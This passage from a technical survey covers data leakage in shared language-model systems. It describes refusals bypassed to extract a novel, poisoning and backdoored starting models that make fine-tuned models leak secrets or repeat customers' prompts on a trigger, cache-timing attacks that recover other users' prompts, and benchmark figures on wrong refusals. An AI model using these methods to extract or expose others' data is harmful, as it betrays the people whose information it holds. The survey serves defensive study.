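The owner of a shared model could instruct it not to discuss restricted subjects, or train it to refuse. Either measure makes leaks less frequent, but the information stays in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the refusals of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered 95.8% of a novel from it.

A refusal also depends on the model recognising that a question touches on something restricted. The lawyer who asks about typical takeover terms has not mentioned the other client, so the question gives the model no reason to refuse. A model that refuses everyone is useless to people entitled to an answer. *Permit* (2026), a paper on controlling what models generate, points out that safety training encourages a model to obey fixed boundaries, whereas real organisations set permissions for many roles and levels.

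The owner may also want fewer refusals for other reasons. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a US Defense Department contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected this wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The wording concerned the military's requests in general, not clearances. But a model trained to refuse less often might also refuse less often when only a refusal protects a compartment.

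### Filtering what comes out

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. It can be quite good at catching text with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters can't enforce access rules, because they can't detect whether an answer came from training data that the user isn't allowed to read. For example, "The margin is 12%" might come from a public annual report or a confidential offer.

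A filter could instead compare answers with the restricted documents, but it would miss good paraphrases and disguised information. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, an attacker gets an email assistant to suggest a meeting on 7 May, which reveals that a project's revenue is $7 million. The filter would treat this as an ordinary date. The assistant looked up the revenue in a document, but a figure stored in the model's weights would be just as hard to catch.

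### Telling the model who is asking

The system could tell the model each user's clearance and let it decide what that user may know. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models make such decisions. It uses two collections of databases, Spider and BIRD, with four invented roles for each database, ranging from full access to very little. Each model receives a question, the structure of the database and the user's permissions, and must write a query if the user is entitled to the answer and refuse otherwise.

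In a second design, the model wrote the query without considering permissions, and then a model checked it against them in a separate step. The table shows how many of the requests that should have failed got through, calculated from the published recall figures. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, separate check | BIRD, one step | BIRD, separate check |
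|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.2% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8.1% | 13.2% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 12.4% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 15.8% | 38.7% | 13.1% |

The separate check usually helped, but it made DeepSeek-R1 worse on Spider. It could also do harm when the prompt included worked examples, as with GPT-4o-mini, which let through 37.7% of forbidden BIRD requests with the check and 27.4% without it.

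Fine-tuning the models on permission decisions reduced the failure rate to 7–8% on Spider databases, but the rate was 19–25% on BIRD, which was not used in the fine-tuning. Longer permission lists also made all the designs less reliable.

The models also refused people who were entitled to an answer. On BIRD, nearly half of Llama's refusals were wrong in the one-step design, and almost a quarter were still wrong with the separate check.

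All four models are small or old, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But the test was also easier than protecting secrets in the weights. The permissions were precise and complete, and the restricted data sat in a database that could check the query and reject it if the model got the decision wrong. When the secret is in the weights, no database can reject the query. The percentages therefore measure how well models apply a rule, and don't show how often a trained model would leak.

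Even a very low failure rate makes a leak likely over enough requests. If a model answers one forbidden request in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that it answers at least one of 1,000 such requests is about 63%. A user who wants the secret can also rephrase the question until something works. A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for a company's unpublished holiday rota, but leaking one agent's name could get someone killed. This is why classical systems check permissions in a way that doesn't depend on how somebody words a request.

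### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the US Defense Department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where the companies would combine a copy of a model with the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The official said the department would first test how well models did with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

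The military already used language models with classified data, for instance to analyse targets in Iran, but those models only read the data. The difference matters a great deal for access control:

| | Reading a classified document | Training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the input for one task | In the weights |
| When the system can check permissions | Before each document goes in | Before training, and when someone gets access to the model |
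| Who might receive it | Whoever sees that task's output | Every later user of the model |
| How to get rid of it | Delete the input, output and any stored copies | Go back to earlier weights or train again |

Reading is safe only if the system actually checks each document and deletes the copies. When it does, the ordinary rule against reading up still works, because people still need permission for each document.

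Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that a model trained on classified records could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations resembling past events that never became public. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist, warned in the coverage that such a model could also reveal classified information to users with different clearances. The reported safeguards do not remove this risk, because they mostly concern the data centre and the companies' employees. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the department's new name, promises engineers and safety researchers with clearances for its classified work. Using cleared staff makes leaks to outsiders less likely, but it does not control which analysts may ask the finished model about which countries.

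Later announcements have been about using models on classified networks. On 1 May, the department said it had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). At the end of June, its AI chief said it was considering taking its chatbot platform GenAI.mil, which then had 1.7 million users, to higher classification levels (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). None of these statements means that training on classified data has begun.

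The department's dispute with Anthropic shows why putting secrets into a model's weights makes the model harder to replace. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. The official in charge said he wanted several models because the lead changes hands so often. The department can replace a model that only reads documents and leave the documents where they are. If it had trained each model on classified data, it would have to train every replacement on that data too, and guard or destroy the old weights.

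### One assistant for the whole company

Companies face the same problem with more ordinary secrets. Bhatt and colleagues imagine an employee, Bob, who does not work in human resources but uses a model fine-tuned on that department's files. He might accidentally learn about pay policies when he asks for help with an email. German lists law firms' case documents, drug companies' research reports and banks' due diligence memos as similar cases. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst whom he interviewed, calls the problem a Catch-22, because an assistant can't do its job without learning more than it should.

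Companies' labels are often less orderly than the military's. A shared folder may have its own access list, which changes whenever somebody joins or leaves a project. When an employee loses access to a single training document, Bhatt and colleagues' rule would require the company to revoke that employee's access to the model too. To let every employee use the model, the company can train it only on files that every employee may read, and these probably leave out most of what would make the model useful. Microsoft has built a first version of the rule into Copilot Tuning, a service that fine-tunes models on customers' own data.

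Public sources make it hard to establish how often a deployed model has leaked one department's training data to another. Bob is invented, and Carlini and colleagues were running an experiment when they recovered secrets from models trained on Enron emails. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that customers had found Microsoft's Copilot could let them read human resources documents and chief executives' emails. But Copilot normally looks documents up when somebody asks a question, so the cause was probably overly broad file permissions, not memorised training data. A leak through the weights would be harder to notice, because the user would see a plausible sentence with no file name, and the system would have no record of anyone opening a forbidden file. An organisation that did notice would have little reason to publish it, and if the data were classified, the details would probably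 be classified too.

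## Poisoning that makes a model leak

An employee like Bob might come across another department's data by accident. An attacker can make such leaks much more likely by adding text to a model's training data or by supplying the model a company starts from. The attacker doesn't need access to the data that leaks.

### Making one record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who wants to learn about records that other people contributed to a training set. The attacker adds data to the set once and can then only query the trained model.

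The poison makes the true record look like an exception, so that including it in the training data changes the model's behaviour a great deal. Training the model to fit the record more closely would not help, because the model would then fit it whether or not the victim's copy was in the data.

Tramèr and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured how many training images a membership inference attack could identify while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. The attack identified 7% without poisoning and 59% with eight poisoned images for each target. For one picture of a ship, an unpoisoned model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98%, whether or not it had trained on the picture. After poisoning, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the model had trained on the picture and at most 2.4% if it hadn't.

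Poisoning raised the attack's success rate most for the images that had been safest. The rate rose from 0.1% to 43% among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, but hardly changed for the easiest. Poisoning also reduced the computation needed, because the attack worked nearly as well without the 128 reference models that its strongest version uses.

For text, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia, with a random six-digit secret in each training set. The maximum exposure for such a secret is 19.9 bits.

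| What the attacker could do | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Only query the model | 3.1 bits |
| Poison the data | 7.3 bits |
| Train reference models | 7.4 bits |
| Both | 11.4 bits |

With reference models, poisoning cut the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230. But this best case assumes the attacker can also choose the text that comes before the secret. Without that control, exposure reached only 9.2 bits. The poison made up about 0.3% of the text, so the abstract's figure of under 0.1% does not apply here.

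An attacker who supplies half the training data can poison it to expose everyone else's records at once. Suppose two hospitals train a model together and use cryptography to hide their files from each other. The cryptography protects the files during training but does not limit what an attacker can learn from the finished model. In an equivalent test with images, an attack that identified half of the honest party's records also wrongly flagged 24% of other records without poisoning, but only 3% with it.

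### Poison that arrives before the secret

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) tested larger language models and an attacker who knows very little about the secret. Its scenario was a company that fine-tunes a model on its employees' messages. Most of the experiments used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Enron emails. The secret was a 12-digit number that appeared twice in the emails. Before reaching the secret, the model was trained on some short, ordinary-looking poisoned sentences.

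The researchers recovered the whole number in about 10% of runs when they used 50 poisoned sentences on random subjects. When the attacker could guess what kind of text would surround the secret, such as a short biography, the rate reached 40%, and it was about 80% in the most favourable settings. They never recovered a secret from an unpoisoned model. Larger models leaked more across the three sizes tested (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), and the extraction rate was about 20 percentage points higher for a secret that appeared twice than for one that appeared once.

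The poison makes the model more likely to memorise a certain kind of information that appears later in training, even though the poison does not contain the secret itself. This tendency can last. Panda and colleagues added the poison about a third of the way through pretraining, trained on clean text for 10,000 steps and only then introduced the secret, which they still recovered in about 30% of runs. When they added the poison at the end of pretraining, the rate was almost 10%.

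The model retained the secret for much less time, and the extraction rate fell to zero after 1,000 further steps on clean text. The headline rates are based on an attacker who can query the model at every training step, including immediately after it trains on the secret. An outsider normally can't do this, so the rates are closer to an upper limit for this method than to an estimate of what would happen at a real company.

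These two works are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small and the secrets artificial. Later research has extended the idea to other settings, such as the poisoned maths questions of Furukawa and Oprea. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Mamun, Doan and Zaree, 2026) reports extraction rates of up to 100% for language models, with an attacker who has no access to the target record. But Furukawa and Oprea describe that attack as relying on known openings of records, so the attacker needs to know something about the record, and the 100% rate is the best case.

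### Starting models that capture data

A malicious supplier of a starting model has much more control than someone who adds a few sentences to the training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of an image model and of BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters. The changes made fine-tuning store some of the customer's examples in the weights almost unchanged. Each altered part of the network captures one example and then shuts down, so that later training doesn't overwrite the example.

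The attack recovered dozens of complete examples, including nearly perfect copies of questions from the data used to fine-tune BERT. The attacker needs white-box access to the fine-tuned model to read them, for example if the customer publishes it. Feng and Tramèr tested the attack only on classifiers and only with fine-tuning that changes all the weights, leaving LoRA for later work. The tampering reduced accuracy, which a customer might notice.

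With query access alone, they could determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. They could also reconstruct data this way, but only from a small image network that accepted arbitrary numbers as input.

Their results also matter for differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change what a model outputs. For every possible result of training,

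> P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure and ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000. Many developers accept such loose budgets because they expect real attacks to learn much less than the formula allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that a corrupted starting model can bring the actual leakage close to the limit, so a budget that seems adequate for a trustworthy model may be unsafe for an untrusted one.

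In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and others used corrupted starting models to improve membership inference with queries alone. For language models, the supplier picks a record it already has and makes the model memorise it. Fine-tuning makes the model partly forget the record if the customer's data lacks it, so how well the model remembers the record afterwards reveals whether it was there. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments used smaller models and that nobody has verified whether the attack transfers to larger ones.

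### Recovering a customer's prompts

The strongest evidence for data theft from modern language models comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They planted backdoors in four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, as a customer would. A secret trigger made the fine-tuned model repeat prompts from those examples. After fine-tuning, the attacker could only send queries and read the replies.

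They scored each extracted prompt by how much of its opening matched a real one:

> match = 2 × length of the shared opening / (length of the real prompt + length of the extracted prompt)

If two 20-token prompts agree on their first ten tokens and then differ, the match is 50%. The table gives the best match in ten attempts, averaged over different openings, for one general-purpose dataset:

| Model | Without backdoor | With backdoor |
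|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.4% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.0% | 81.3% |

In the most successful realistic test, the researchers recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 prompts word for word. The share rose to 94.9% for the largest model when the attacker knew how all the prompts began. The backdoor changed scores on a general knowledge test by no more than one percentage point, so a customer comparing models would have no reason to be suspicious.

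The attack recovers the customer's prompts but not the answers. This can still be serious, because a prompt may contain a patient's history or a confidential contract. However, recovering most of a dataset took on the order of 100,000 sampled replies or more, so an operator who monitors or limits queries might notice.

The attack also depends on a training setting that the customer controls. It works when the model is fine-tuned to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which was the default in the popular software Zhang and colleagues used. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on the answers, the best match fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than for the model without a backdoor. This change does not protect secrets in the answers.

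Other measures helped much less. Fine-tuning with LoRA, compressing the finished model and adding safety examples left most of the leakage in place, and more passes over the customer's data generally increased it. Asking the model for its training prompts could expose a backdoor with a plainly worded trigger, but not one with a meaningless trigger. Scanners that look for a fixed payload would probably work poorly too, because the output depends on the customer's training data.

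An attacker could also exploit model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a published model whose data-stealing behaviour carries over to the merged model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) covers another possible route, malicious code that comes with a downloaded model. A company that inspects only the weights would not find this code.

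### From a low domain to a high one

Suppose a ministry fine-tunes a model on unclassified manuals written by contractors, one of whom has poisoned a manual, and then trains it further on secret reports. If that contractor can later use the model, they might use a trigger to extract parts of the reports. The backdoor would then leak information from the secret domain to the unclassified one.

Researchers have demonstrated several parts of this chain, but never all of it across real security domains:

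| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A low-level contributor influences the model | Demonstrated with web data, fine-tuning data and downloaded models |
| The influence lasts until the high-level training | Demonstrated by Panda and colleagues over 10,000 clean steps |
| The later data becomes easier to extract | Demonstrated with artificial secrets and public datasets |
| The contributor can query the model after that training | An assumption about how the organisation uses it |
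| Classified or departmental files reach the contributor | Inferred from the other steps |

The second and third steps are more plausible for a short fine-tuning run than Panda and colleagues' forgetting result suggests. Zhang and colleagues made five passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 48, which took about 520 steps. By the end, the model had therefore seen every example repeatedly within the last 520 or so steps.

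An organisation can most easily break the chain at the fourth step. If it labels the model according to all its training data, the contractor loses access once the secret reports are added to that data. The attacker then needs a cleared accomplice or some way for the model's output to reach a lower level, such as a summary that an official releases without noticing what it contains. None of these experiments tested such a route.

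Traditional secrecy rules would not keep poisoned data out, because they allow information to flow from low to high security levels. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described the reverse rule for integrity, under which a trusted program may not read less trusted data. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost every language model from high-security work, because they learned from the public web.

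### Defences against one problem or both

A defence against poisoning does not necessarily reduce leakage, or the other way round:

| Defence | Effect on poisoning | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and checksums | Can exclude untrusted data and altered copies of models | None on data the model legitimately learns |
| Removing duplicates | Little, because an attacker can vary the poison | Makes repeated secrets harder to extract |
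| Scanning for triggers | Finds some backdoors | None if the model leaks without a trigger |
| Training only on answers | None | Protects prompts but not answers |
| Restricting who may query the model | None | Limits who can receive the data |
| Differential privacy | Limits the influence of single records | Limits leakage of each protected record, even with poison present |
| Separate models, each started from trusted weights | Keeps out poison from other domains | Keeps other domains' data out of the weights |

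Wen and others recommend checksums as a short-term measure against altered copies of public models. A checksum can't help if the original publisher is the attacker, because it only confirms that the customer received the publisher's file.

Differential privacy comes closest to addressing the combined attack, because its guarantee holds for any training set, including a poisoned one. Its limit on the poisoning itself is much weaker. The privacy budget for a group of k records is k × ε, so with ε = 1, the guarantee allows 50 poisoned documents to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^50, which is no practical limit. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning also does not remove a backdoor already in the starting model.

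Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy stopped nearly all extraction but greatly reduced accuracy. On a set of maths problems, the best match fell from 83.0% to 3.0% at ε = 4 and to 4.2% at ε = 100, while accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2% and 4.6% respectively. The unprotected model was already so poor at these problems that the test is weak evidence of how much accuracy a well-tuned model would lose. The protection at ε = 100 is consistent with Feng and Tramèr, because detecting that a record was in the data is much easier than recovering its text.

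Mamun and colleagues say that their attack bypasses even defences based on differential privacy. No attack can break a correctly applied guarantee, but an attack can still succeed if the privacy budget, ε, is large, or if a secret appears in more records than the guarantee covers. An organisation that relies on differential privacy therefore has to choose ε on the assumption that an attacker may have poisoned the data, and count how many records contain the same secret.

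## Leaks between users of one running model

Even a model trained only on public text, with no secrets in its weights, can be part of a system that passes one user's information to another. The service that runs the model keeps data of its own, and many users may share the same store:

| What the service keeps | What it contains | How it could reach another user |
|---|---|---|
| Cached computation | Intermediate results for recent prompts | A matching prompt gets a faster answer |
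| Conversation memory | Past chats, or an agent's notes on them | The service loads the wrong person's notes |
| Logs | Prompts and answers, kept for debugging or billing | Someone with access to the logs reads them |
| Retrieval index | Documents the model can look up | A search returns a document the user may not open |
| Per-customer adapter | Extra weights trained on one customer's files | The service attaches it to another customer's request |

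An adapter can memorise text, as any other weights can, but the service chooses which adapter to use for each request, so using the wrong one would be a fault in the service. The operator can delete anything in the table without retraining the underlying model.

### How a prompt cache works

For each token in a prompt, a language model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have identical keys and values up to the first token where they differ. A service can store these results in a key-value cache and skip that part of the calculation when another prompt starts the same way.

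The savings can be large because many prompts begin with the same long instructions. OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input tokens in its GPT-5 models (Fahey, 2026, *CacheProbe*). Providers say they keep cached entries for about five minutes to 24 hours (Sun and Xiao, 2026, *Where the Savings Go*).

The cache becomes a security problem when customers share it. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the known attacks to one cause: the service looks up entries by the prompt's text alone, regardless of who sent it.

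### What a fast answer gives away

Suppose an employee pastes a confidential press release into an AI assistant. The service takes 400 ms to start answering a text of this length, or 80 ms if the text is already in the cache. A journalist who has what may be a leaked copy sends it to the same service from their own account to check whether it is genuine. If the answer starts after 80 ms, somebody has recently sent that text. The journalist doesn't learn who sent it or see the employee's conversation.

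Real response times also vary with network conditions and server load. Suppose these add 500 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 160 ms. Cached texts then take 580 ms on average and new ones 900 ms. If the journalist treats anything below 740 ms as cached, the threshold is one standard deviation from each average, so about 16% of the guesses are wrong. Averaging nine independent readings would reduce the standard deviation to 160 / √9, or about 53 ms, and the error rate to about 0.1%.

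But the journalist can't simply repeat the test, because the first attempt puts the press release in the cache and later attempts would find the journalist's own copy.

### Which providers shared their caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used one account to send prompts of 5,000 random letters, and another to send prompts whose first 95% was identical. They compared response times for 250 of the second account's prompts with those for 250 entirely new prompts. They counted a difference only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

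They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache across customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the only model affected was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

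The test could miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits but showed no measurable difference in response time. (Its reports indicated that it kept users apart.)

After Gu and colleagues notified the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results came out. When Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, he found no sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly.

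The sharing reappeared when customers sent requests through OpenRouter, a company that forwards them to many providers. OpenRouter used its own credentials with each provider, so its customers looked like a single organisation to that provider. Whenever Groq returned a cache count to Fahey, it showed a hit on another account's prompt. Fireworks' response times also revealed sharing. With OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed a hit. Sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

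Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same weakness in five open-source programs for forwarding requests. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's prompts through all five programs, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so the researchers didn't need to time the responses. In the OpenAI tests, the second customer saw 1,408 cached tokens for a prompt the first had sent and zero for an unrelated one.

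They also tested the closed models used most on OpenRouter during one week in summer 2026. Of 28 model listings, 12 let one account detect another's prompts on at least one route, and one did not on the route tested. Results for 11 listings were inconclusive, and four listings were not tested. These figures don't show what share of all requests was exposed.

A forwarding company can't always solve this by getting more credentials. Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two credentials in one organisation still share a cache. Anthropic's direct service separates caches by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A company with more customers than separate caches has to make some customers share a cache.

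### From a single guess to a whole prompt

These audits mostly show that someone can confirm a text they already have. To discover an unknown prompt, an attacker would have to guess each token in turn and check which guess extends the match. Gu and colleagues could not do this in practice, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single mistake ruins every later guess.

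Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, did much better on their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B with the SGLang software. They observed the order of the answers instead of measuring delays. SGLang first processed the waiting requests that shared the most text with the cache, so a correct guess moved ahead of wrong ones. Another language model supplied likely guesses.

Wu and colleagues reported a success rate of 95% without prior knowledge and 99% when the attacker knew the template the victim had filled in, but these rates include partial recoveries. Among 180 prompts from a commercial template marketplace, they recovered only 56 in full and another 102 in part when they knew nothing in advance. Background knowledge greatly reduced the number of guesses needed. In one example, a fragment of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without it and 24 with it. When they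 knew the template for a health prompt, they recovered a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 requests.

The attack also needs the victim's text to stay in memory. Recovery became much less complete with more than 200 simulated users, who together sent about 0.8 requests a second. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where the attacker's request might reach a different machine from the victim's.

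On one commercial service, Sun and colleagues recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted from a second account. Each word was one of four known options, so the sequence contained only 16 bits. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. They calculate that recovery would take 98,370 requests if there were 2,048 possible words at each position. The experiment shows that recovery can work on a real service, but reading a stranger's unknown prompt would be much harder.

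Making the cache less precise can force an attacker to make even more guesses. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposes sharing text only in units of several tokens. If an attacker has 50 plausible candidates for each token, a two-token unit has 2,500 possible combinations. But this doesn't stop someone who already has a copy of a long document from checking whether another customer used it.

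### Retrieved documents and mistaken identities

A private question can leak through the public documents that a service retrieves to answer it. Sun and Xiao tested this with LlamaIndex, a common tool for connecting models to document collections. They divided 48 Wikipedia articles into 429 passages. When a simulated victim asked a question, the tool added relevant passages to the model's prompt, and those passages remained in the shared cache.

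The attacker had to identify which of four passages the tool had retrieved first. They chose correctly in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% on a server at half capacity, against 25% by guessing. If a passage concerned a rare illness, the attacker could learn what the victim had asked about without seeing the question. The task was easier in the test because the attacker knew when each question arrived and the four passages included the right one.

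Checking permissions before retrieval would not stop this leak, since everyone may read Wikipedia. The leak reveals who needed the passage and when. Logs can reveal the same information, even if they record only document names.

A service sometimes gives one person's data to another. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. The company traced this to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch cached user data. If a request ended at the wrong moment, its reply could remain in a shared connection, and the next person's request could receive it. OpenAI said the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The language model did not cause the leak, so tests of its weights or answers would not have found the bug.

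A prompt cache could produce a similar mix-up. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) mentions earlier work showing that a request can read another prompt's stored results when both prompts produce the same cache key. The model would then base its answer partly on someone else's text.

An agent's memory can leak information between users even when the underlying software has no bugs. Suppose an agent for a consulting firm saves the note "the client will accept 12% less" after a negotiation. If the agent uses one memory for all projects, it may load that note when someone on a rival client's team asks for negotiating advice. The operator can prevent this by labeling every note with its project and limiting each search to notes from the current project.

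### Why hiding cache hits is not enough

Sun and Xiao show that, on common serving software, a provider can't hide hits in a shared cache by delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones. When the server skips part of a calculation because the result is cached, it starts the next request in the queue sooner. In one test on an idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68–69 ms earlier. An attacker who had sent those requests could detect the hit even if the provider perfectly disguised the response to the cached text.

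This also gets round the problem of repeated tests, because a single test produces several readings. Sun and Xiao measured success by the attacker's advantage:

> advantage = P(attacker answers "cached" when it is) − P(attacker answers "cached" when it is not)

The attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In tests that replayed recorded traffic from a real service on one server at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. But if only one in 1,000 texts the attacker tests is in the cache, the attacker can be sure only that at least 14% of the positive results are correct.

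Random delays help only if they are long. The 20 ms of noise evaluated in *Governing the KV Cache* left the attacker's advantage above 0.98 on a busy server. On an idle server, reducing the advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the attack and the length of the cached text. With delays that long, the cache would no longer make the service faster.

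Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any way of disguising hits. If the largest permitted advantage is ε, and k other accounts sent the cached text, then a customer's average benefit from their copies is at most

> R × k × ε

where R is the range of possible benefits. In the press-release example without network noise, R is at most 400 ms. With one other account and an advantage of 0.01, the average saving can't exceed 4 ms, compared with the 320 ms that an undisguised hit saves. The proof covers customers with limited request rates and assumes, among other things, that the length of the victim's answers doesn't depend on the secret. Sun and Xiao did not measure a commercial service.

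### Separate caches, sessions and machines

The more reliable remedy is to include a secret value for each security domain in the cache key, so that a prompt can match only entries from its own domain. The serving program vLLM supports this. A law firm's own software has to supply a different value for each case, because one value for the whole firm would not separate opposing clients' cases.

The estimated cost of separating caches depends on how much text customers' prompts share. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send the same long openings. But coding agents now begin their prompts with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. Sun and colleagues simulated 5,713 requests with such openings and found that complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public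 instructions and separating everything after them cost 1.7–2.5% more than a shared cache. Both estimates depend on assumed prices and cache rules.

Sharing public instructions still reveals that somebody uses them, which is usually harmless. Sharing every public document would be riskier, as the Wikipedia experiment shows. *Mirage* (2026) describes systems that try to identify sensitive text automatically and share the rest, but their protection depends on classifying the text correctly.

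Clearing state between sessions limits how long data remains available to the wrong person. The operator has to clear the cache, the conversation and temporary files, and close open connections. The user then loses the earlier conversation, and the service has to process long documents again. Operators often have to keep logs for security investigations, so logs need their own access rule, at least as strict as the rule for the most sensitive prompt they contain.

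An organisation can run the model on separate machines for each classification level. This also removes signals that separate cache keys leave in place. For example, a secret prompt that produces a very long answer may slow down other people's requests on the same machine.

The main drawback of separate machines is idle capacity. Suppose one level needs six machines at its busiest and another needs four at a different time of day, and together they never need more than seven. Separating them takes ten machines instead of seven, or 43% more. The extra machines provide little protection if both levels still write to the same log or search the same document index.

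## Keeping security domains apart

Refusals and filters are unreliable because the restricted information is already in the weights of a model that everyone uses. An organisation can instead put that information in a separate model, in a removable part of a shared model, or in documents that the model reads only after a permission check. In each design, software outside the model decides what a user can access, so a cleverly worded question can't change the decision.

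### One model per domain

The organisation takes a model trained only on data that all its users may read, makes a copy for each domain, and fine-tunes each copy only on that domain's files. Changing a legal department file then can't alter the weights of the sales department's model. The design satisfies noninterference, the rule that restricted data must not affect anything an uncleared user sees. An auditor can check this by comparing the list of training files with the list of people who have access.

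Storing and running the copies is expensive. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so 20 domains need 280 gigabytes. The lost learning may be a bigger problem, because a department with few files gets a poor model even if a neighbouring department's files would have taught it most of the same vocabulary. A lawyer with access to two departments has to ask two models the same question, and neither model can combine information from both departments.

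The organisation could train a model for every combination of clearances, but for m domains there are

> 2^m − 1

combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains and about 10^15 for 50.

Training only on public data avoids the problem but makes the model much worse. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, treated 50 Reddit forums as security domains and tested GPT-2 on text from all of them. Its average perplexity was 55.5 without fine-tuning and 29.8 after fine-tuning on all the forums together.

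Separate models can still leak information between security domains if one was built from another domain's model. For example, a team that starts from the legal department's model because it already writes well about contracts also inherits what that model learned from the department's files. If the starting model is corrupted, every model built from it is affected.

### A shared base with removable parts

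A domain doesn't need a complete copy of the model. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns,

> W_domain = W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. If d is 4,096 and r is 64, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. The organisation can keep one copy of W in memory and add the correction for whichever domain the user may access.

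Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *AdapterSwap*. In their example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, and the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supplies.

If each adapter is trained on only one domain, and the base model only on data that everyone may read, no forbidden text has influenced the weights used to produce an answer. This guarantee holds however the model behaves, as long as the surrounding software loads the right adapter.

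When a user has access to 30 adapters, the software also has to choose the relevant ones. Tiwari and colleagues point out that this choice can leak information too. A router trained on every domain's files carries information about all of those domains, and that information can affect which permitted adapters it selects and how much weight it gives each one.

### How the systems route a query

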